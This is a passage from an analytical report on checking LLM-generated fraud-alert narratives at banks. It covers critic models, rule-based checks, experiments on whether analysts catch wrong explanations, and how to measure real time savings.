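| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 (57%) |

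The mixed pair found 21 more errors for the same number of reviews. Neither model in the pair found the remaining 65 errors. Claude's review alone found 56 errors and GPT-5.4's alone found 64, so if the two had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 96.

GPT-5.4 may also be the better reviewer. On the 29 texts that allowed a comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, found only 20 percent of the errors per review when it was also given the original instructions, compared with 27 percent for Claude without them. A bank that chose a weak reviewer just because it came from another provider could therefore catch fewer errors.

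Every reviewer had trouble finding omissions. GPT-5.4, with the instructions, found 58 percent of the factual errors but only 21 percent of the omissions. Song scored the reviews with a program that matched line numbers and keywords, and did not check the matches by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The reviewers also had no source to compare with the text, so a reviewer with the customer's file might do considerably better.

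### Programs and models on the same checks

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compares a program with two language models on the same 744 checks of 97 simulated phone calls to an electricity company. The checks covered whether an automated agent had stated the right amounts, kept account details secret until the caller was verified, and made the right changes to the account. The researchers work for Veris AI, which builds simulations for testing AI agents.

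One model agreed with the program on 737 checks and the other on 736, leaving 15 disagreements in total. A review found that the model was right in 7 and the program in 8. All the program's mistakes came from interpreting speech. For example, it mistook a postal code for a quantity and confused a number of payments with a number of months. The models overlooked parts of the evidence or gave verdicts that contradicted what they had just quoted.

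The program and both models agreed on all 151 checks that required only the record of the agent's actions, such as whether it had used a forbidden tool. The review covered only disagreements, so the program and a model could have made the same mistake without anyone noticing. The 99 percent agreement rate therefore doesn't measure how often a second model catches an error.

Precise questions seem to help. When the model judged whole calls against general descriptions, it agreed with the program on 76 of 88, compared with 85 when it had specific checks and the relevant evidence for each. A bank could likewise ask a critic whether most of the money left the account within two days, rather than whether the narrative is accurate.

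Programs compare things reliably but can't check whether the comparison makes sense. In one case from Pavlíček and colleagues, the claim was that a vegan diet saves 365 animals a year. A model cited a passage about "a prank website called React 365" as counter-evidence, though it was about a different story. The program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and a small model accepted it as a refutation. In another case, three figures between 8 and 11 percent contradicted the claim that tourism makes up 24 percent of Kenya's economy. The auditing model accepted the figures, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't specify a time period.

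*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that leading models, when judging whether evidence met a requirement, sometimes accepted partial evidence as complete and sometimes added requirements of their own. A second model that accepts partial evidence might therefore approve the recommendation to escalate the invented customer's alert, even though the alert met only one of the policy's two conditions.

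A sensible division of labour for the invented customer might look like this:

| What the narrative does | Who should check it |
|---|---|
| Gives the total as $14,850 from 41 senders | A program, by adding up the payments |
| Says the newest account is 12 days old | A program, by comparing dates |
| Says the nine-year relationship raised the score | A program, by comparing the sign with the SHAP table, once an extractor has read the sentence |
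| Says the payments fit a known type of mule activity | A model or a person, using the bank's definition of that type |
| Says the customer opened the account to hide criminal money | A person, unless the bank forbids claims about motive |
| Leaves out the nine-year relationship | A program can notice the gap, but a model or person must decide whether it misleads |

If OCBC added a field for each feature's direction instead of using an extractor, the program would have to write the sentence that states the direction. Otherwise, the prose could be wrong even when the field was right.

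### A critic and 1,000 narratives

Suppose a bank produces 1,000 narratives and 100 of them are faulty. Its critic catches 80 percent of the faulty ones and rejects 5 percent of the correct ones. If the critic shares some of the writer's blind spots, it might catch only 50 percent:

| | Catches 80% | Catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty narratives flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Correct narratives flagged | 45 | 45 |
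| Total flagged | 125 | 95 |
| Total passed | 875 | 905 |
| Faulty narratives among those passed | 20 (2.3%) | 50 (5.5%) |

Without a critic, 10 percent of the narratives that reach analysts would be faulty, so even the weaker critic nearly halves the rate. But the bank can't tell how well a critic works by counting its flags, because fewer flags could mean either a weaker critic or better narratives. To find out, the bank would have to check a sample of the narratives that passed.

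These rates are invented. The critic that Chen and colleagues tested on company filings performed close to the better one, catching about 78 percent of errors with a 3 percent false alarm rate, but narratives about alerts could be easier or harder to check. The better critic would flag about 38 of the narratives for OCBC's 302 monthly alerts and miss about 6 errors.

If a better writer made errors in only 20 of the 1,000 narratives, the same critic would flag 16 of those along with 49 correct ones, so about three out of four flags would be false alarms. The remaining errors might also be harder to catch. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), where models wrote database queries, a critic helped less when a stronger model had written the query, probably because the errors were subtler.

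The second model also misses some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 faulty narratives contain a wrong number and the other 50 contain an unsupported inference, such as a guess about the customer's motive. At the miss rates Chen and colleagues measured, the second model would miss about 3 of the wrong numbers and 13 of the inferences. Inferences would then make up about four out of five of the remaining errors, up from half. They are also the hardest errors for an analyst to disprove from the customer's record.

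## Whether analysts notice a wrong explanation

Any error that a critic misses reaches the analyst, who has the last chance to catch it before a decision. Few experiments have tested how well people catch such errors. Those with professional fraud analysts showed them lists of features instead of narratives, while those that used text from language models recruited members of the public. These experiments suggest that people often accept a wrong answer when a fluent explanation comes with it. None measured how often a bank's analysts notice a reversed SHAP sign.

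### Three fraud analysts, two experiments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional fraud analysts real payments to an online retailer and asked them to accept or decline each one. The retailer's model had been unsure about all these payments. Half were fraudulent, so an analyst who guessed would be right half the time.

For 200 payments, the analysts had only the transaction data, such as addresses and earlier purchases. For another 200, they also had the model's score. For the remaining 900, they had the data, the score and a list of the six features that contributed most to it, with features that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green. The contributions came from SHAP or one of two similar methods, LIME and TreeInterpreter.

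In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran a more realistic version with the same three analysts and payments they had not seen before. Only 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent, which was the actual rate. The analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 payments, and two conditions were placebos whose "explanations" listed random or irrelevant features.

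| What the analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 |
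| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 |

In 2021, the analysts were most accurate without any help from the model. Seeing its score made them 15 seconds faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, to hardly better than guessing. Adding an explanation recovered 6 to 9 of those points, although this gain could be due to chance.

In 2022, the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. The explanations left their accuracy about the same and slowed them by 6 to 16 seconds per payment. Accuracy is a weak measure here, since an analyst who approved everything would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore focused on lost revenue, and counted a missed fraud almost four times as heavily as a wrongly declined payment of the same value. The analysts lost 8.9 percent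 of the possible revenue with the score alone and between 9.7 and 11.6 percent with a genuine explanation, a difference that could again be due to chance.

The score saved an average of 28 seconds per payment in 2022, mostly through fewer escalations. The published times appear to include an assumed ten minutes for each escalated payment, and the share of payments escalated fell from 5.9 to 2.2 percent, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds.

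The two experiments gave different results for the score, perhaps because their fraud rates differed. In both, explanations did not reliably improve on the score alone. But the evidence comes from three people, who went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. In 2022, SHAP was the first kind of explanation they saw and the slowest to use.

The placebos were the closest either experiment came to testing wrong explanations. Their irrelevant features included the seconds in a payment's timestamp and the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts noticed that something was off and rated the quality of their information lower than when they had no explanation. Yet their decisions were about as good as with genuine explanations, and they didn't escalate more payments. Genuine explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure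 of 36 percent of their decisions when they had LIME and 24 percent when they had only the score, but they performed no better with LIME.

A bad explanation can't do much harm if analysts decide from the transaction data, but an experienced analyst might believe a narrative that treats a nine-year relationship as a warning sign. That reason is more plausible than the seconds in a timestamp, which are obviously irrelevant.

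### Why a convincing story can be wrong

Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 90 percent of non-experts found SHAP-based narratives convincing to support their own use of narratives. They credit it to Cedro and Martens, but the figure comes from *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023). In that survey, 66 people recruited online read stories that GPT-4 had written about a classifier's predictions and answered yes or no to whether each one was a convincing interpretation. They answered yes 93.2 percent of the time.

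The participants saw the person's or team's features but not the SHAP values, so they could not have noticed a reversed sign. The researchers also planted no errors. The result shows that the stories sounded plausible, but a false story could sound equally plausible.

One of the stories in the paper contains a mistake that readers could catch without SHAP values. It says a rejected loan applicant lives "in their own house", but according to the record, the applicant rents. It also describes savings of less than 100 marks as "significant". The story is still understandable, natural and sufficiently detailed, as Martens and colleagues suggest when they introduce it.

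A separate group of 36 data scientists did see the SHAP values, and they found the stories convincing in 77.8 percent of cases. Five objected that the stories made assumptions beyond the data. The group's greater scepticism could come from seeing the values or from their training, and the survey can't separate the two.

Martens and colleagues also tested comprehension, and found better evidence for narratives. They asked 68 people to choose the sentence that best summarised why an applicant had received a good or poor credit assessment. When given a narrative, 84 percent chose correctly, compared with 34 percent of the same people when given a SHAP chart. This is a large benefit if the narrative is faithful, but an unfaithful one would convey the wrong reasons just as clearly. Narratives made no difference to how often people chose the same credit decision as the model, which was 44 percent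 either way.

*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) makes the same criticism of research on narratives more generally, arguing that studies often lack convincing evidence that narratives help people detect a model's errors better than the model's output alone does.

### Relying on wrong answers

More recent experiments have given people explanations of both correct and incorrect answers. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Each participant looked at tables describing 20 people and judged either whether each person earned more than a certain income or whether each person would pass a class. GPT-4o predicted every case and was wrong about a quarter to a third of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely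 persuasive style.

None of the explanations improved accuracy. Participants followed GPT-4o's predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so the result needs confirmation, but it would explain why people who relied more on a mostly correct model did not become more accurate.

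Texts written to be extremely persuasive affected reliance less than neutral ones, perhaps because participants distrusted the exaggeration. OCBC's experts look for language that pushes too hard for escalation. Removing it is sensible, but a calm narrative can still lead an analyst to accept a mistaken alert.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems whose answers participants would find hard to check. They gave high school graduates difficult entrance exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an answer was right. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants.

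| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |

In every condition, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. When they saw an argument for the answer, they accepted more correct and more wrong answers. When they saw arguments on both sides, they accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. They nevertheless rated the one-sided argument helpful most often, in 83 percent of cases.

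The differences between conditions are less certain than the general level. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so participants made only about four more mistakes with the one-sided argument, which could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations increase false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by that measure, their participants did worst with no explanation (47 percent) and slightly better with the one-sided argument (44 percent), because the argument also led them to accept more correct answers.

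Analysts are better placed than these participants to notice a wrong explanation because they have years of experience and the customer's file. But when a narrative makes a claim about something outside the file, such as a SHAP value or a motive, the analyst is closer to the position of a student who can't solve the problem.

Participants in the experiments judged whether the model's answer was right, not whether the explanation gave the model's actual reasons. An analyst who correctly confirmed a money mule but overlooked two false reasons in the explanation would count as a success.

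A bank could test its narratives on language models instead of analysts, which would be much cheaper. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did this with narratives about forecasts of household electricity use. The language models estimated how far off each forecast was. Given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, they chose the right range 42 percent of the time. When a narrative was added, they did so 39 percent of the time, a difference that could be chance. In another task, narratives appeared to make them worse at recognising forecasts based on abnormal data. These results are little evidence about people, but they should concern banks that use a model to critique narratives, because a well-written narrative might make the model less likely to find fault too.

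### When an explanation is worth checking

Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offers an explanation for such disappointing results. Fok argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification. For a narrative, one can put the argument in terms of time. Without lowering the quality of the decision, it saves time only if

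reading + checking + remaining work < working without it

Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes for an alert without a narrative. The narrative takes 1 minute to read and leaves 12 minutes of other work. If checking it takes 4 minutes, the total is 17 and the analyst saves 3 minutes. If checking takes 12 minutes, the total is 25 and the analyst loses 5 minutes. Skipping the check is fastest in both cases, at 13 minutes, so a bank that rewards only speed will encourage analysts to skip it.

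Some explanations take more effort to check than others, which may also help explain why research on explanations is inconsistent. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some explanations seem to help people use AI more efficiently, while others increase their reliance on incorrect advice. Explanations that are quick to check would probably improve efficiency, and merely persuasive ones would increase reliance on incorrect advice.

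A single narrative can contain both kinds. Suppose the one about the invented customer includes these three claims:

- The customer received $14,850 from 41 senders in a week.
- The nine-year relationship with the bank raised the score.
- The customer opened the new account to keep criminal money separate.

To check the amount, the analyst needs a list of the relevant week's payments with a total. A link next to the figure that opens this list lets the analyst check it in seconds, much less time than finding the pattern unaided. Searching for the payments in another program could take almost as long as doing the work without the narrative. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) provides some support for such links. In its experiments, sources reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers, though according to the paper, broken links or poor sources presumably wouldn't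 help.

To check what the narrative says about the nine-year relationship, the analyst needs to see the SHAP value of −0.4 and a reminder that a negative value lowers the score. Comparing one sentence with one number is easy, but to check the whole narrative the analyst has to go through the whole table, which is the work the narrative was supposed to replace. Even so, a data scientist in the survey by Martens and colleagues commented that checking a story against the numbers is easier than constructing one from them. That is probably true for someone who reads SHAP values fluently. But only a third of the lay participants could pick the right summary from a SHAP chart, so the readers who benefit most from a narrative may be the least able to check it.

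A bank could make this check much easier by showing only the features that lowered the score, since most of the sign errors Van den Bulck and colleagues counted concerned favourable features. If two or three of OCBC's ten features had negative SHAP values, the bank could list them beside the narrative, and the analyst would only have to check that none of them appeared among the red flags.

The analyst can't check the claim about the motive on any screen unless the bank has a record of why the customer opened the account. Otherwise, the analyst would have to ask the customer or look for other evidence, which is the investigation itself. The sentence therefore saves no work, and it does harm if the analyst believes it and stops looking. It would be better to replace the claim with the question of why the customer opened an account 12 days ago, which would give the analyst the same lead without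 a false statement to disprove.

### Directing attention

This argument may rest on too high a standard for narratives. An analyst can benefit from a narrative without believing it, because it can show where to look. If a narrative misstates the effect of a new account, the analyst may still open that account and find a suspicious payment. A good lead could save much more time than the few minutes lost on a wrong one.

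In interviews after the 2022 experiment, the three fraud analysts said that the explanations had helped them identify which parts of the transaction data to focus on. OCBC's analysts said something similar about their narratives.

This is a better reason to give analysts leads than to give them written explanations. In 2022, the lists of features directed analysts' attention but didn't make their decisions faster or better. The analysts suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen, so that they wouldn't have to scan the entire transaction. A bank could do this by highlighting the new account, the 41 senders and the nine-year relationship in the customer's file. The highlights would contain no sentences that could be false, but they could still mark the wrong details.

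A narrative that lists only red flags directs the analyst to the evidence for the suspicion and away from other facts. An analyst who has already formed a hypothesis may also look less carefully for evidence against it. Including evidence on both sides would reduce this problem, an idea that the results of Palod and colleagues weakly support. A practical way to do this is to include a separate list of contradicting evidence, as Torres and colleagues require.

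### Whether time savings include checking

FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says AI agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The saving could be large or small, depending on whether research time includes the time analysts spend checking the agents' findings.

Suppose research on an alert used to take 40 minutes and now takes 20. If the 20 minutes include all checks, the bank saves half the time. If an analyst then spends another 15 minutes checking, the bank saves only 5 minutes, or an eighth. If nobody checks, the bank saves the full 20 minutes but may later make mistaken decisions and have to reopen cases.

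A large saving is plausible if the agents mainly collect documents from different systems, because this is slow work for a person and an analyst can quickly confirm that a document is genuine by opening the original. The saving is less plausible if the agents mainly interpret the evidence, because the analyst has to repeat much of the reasoning to check it.

Other reports of speed have similar gaps. OCBC's analysts said narratives helped them reach a first hypothesis sooner, which isn't the same as reaching a decision sooner. Naik and colleagues converted a satisfaction rating into the 61 percent time saving they claimed for SAR drafts. Even in the carefully designed experiment by Marusich and colleagues, timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared word by word on the screen. The published times therefore leave out most of the reading and can't show whether the explanations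 made people faster overall.

A fair measurement would run from when the analyst opens the alert to the final decision, and include any time colleagues spend on it after an escalation. Amarasinghe and colleagues did almost exactly this when they added ten minutes for each escalation. Without that addition, the score would have saved about 6 seconds per payment instead of 28.

### What studies of fraud systems leave out

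Gabani examined 18 sources on language models for fraud, scams and investigations, and found that only three reported any evidence from people or users. None reported the time or the cost in dollars per decision, and none tested whether the models' stated probabilities were reliable. Most reported accuracy on existing datasets, improvements from retrieving evidence, or results from individual cases.

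The three studies may not all help in judging whether analysts notice errors. In one, Shuster and colleagues evaluated 500 card fraud investigations, but a language model scored the findings, not an analyst. Another experiment showed 750 people phishing warnings with explanations written by either a language model or a human. It measured whether they clicked on links and how much they trusted the warnings, which is useful for protecting customers but provides little evidence about professional reviewers. That leaves a comparison with reviewers in a study of telephone fraud.

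The count is limited because Gabani coded the sources alone and stopped in May 2026, before OCBC described its system. Banks may also have tested their analysts without publishing the results, since details of fraud controls can help criminals, but other banks can't rely on unpublished results. Gabani recommends that developers report reviewers' accuracy, their workload and how often they rely too much on the model. For narratives, a bank would also need to know which kinds of false statement reviewers notice.

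A bank could test whether analysts notice wrong explanations by using a few hundred closed alerts whose narratives it has carefully corrected. It would leave some narratives unchanged and plant one error (a wrong amount, a reversed SHAP direction or an invented motive) in each of the others. Analysts who had not worked on these cases would review them as usual, without knowing which narratives contained errors. For half the alerts, the screen would also show the SHAP values and links to the payments. The bank could then compare how many errors of each kind the analysts reported, how many decisions the errors changed, and how long each review took.

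If analysts caught 50 of 100 planted errors of one kind, the measured detection rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more if only a few analysts took part. At OCBC's pace of 302 alerts a month for three analysts, testing all three kinds of error would take a team that size about a month, plus time to review the correct narratives. Because the cases are closed, missing a planted error would not harm any customer.
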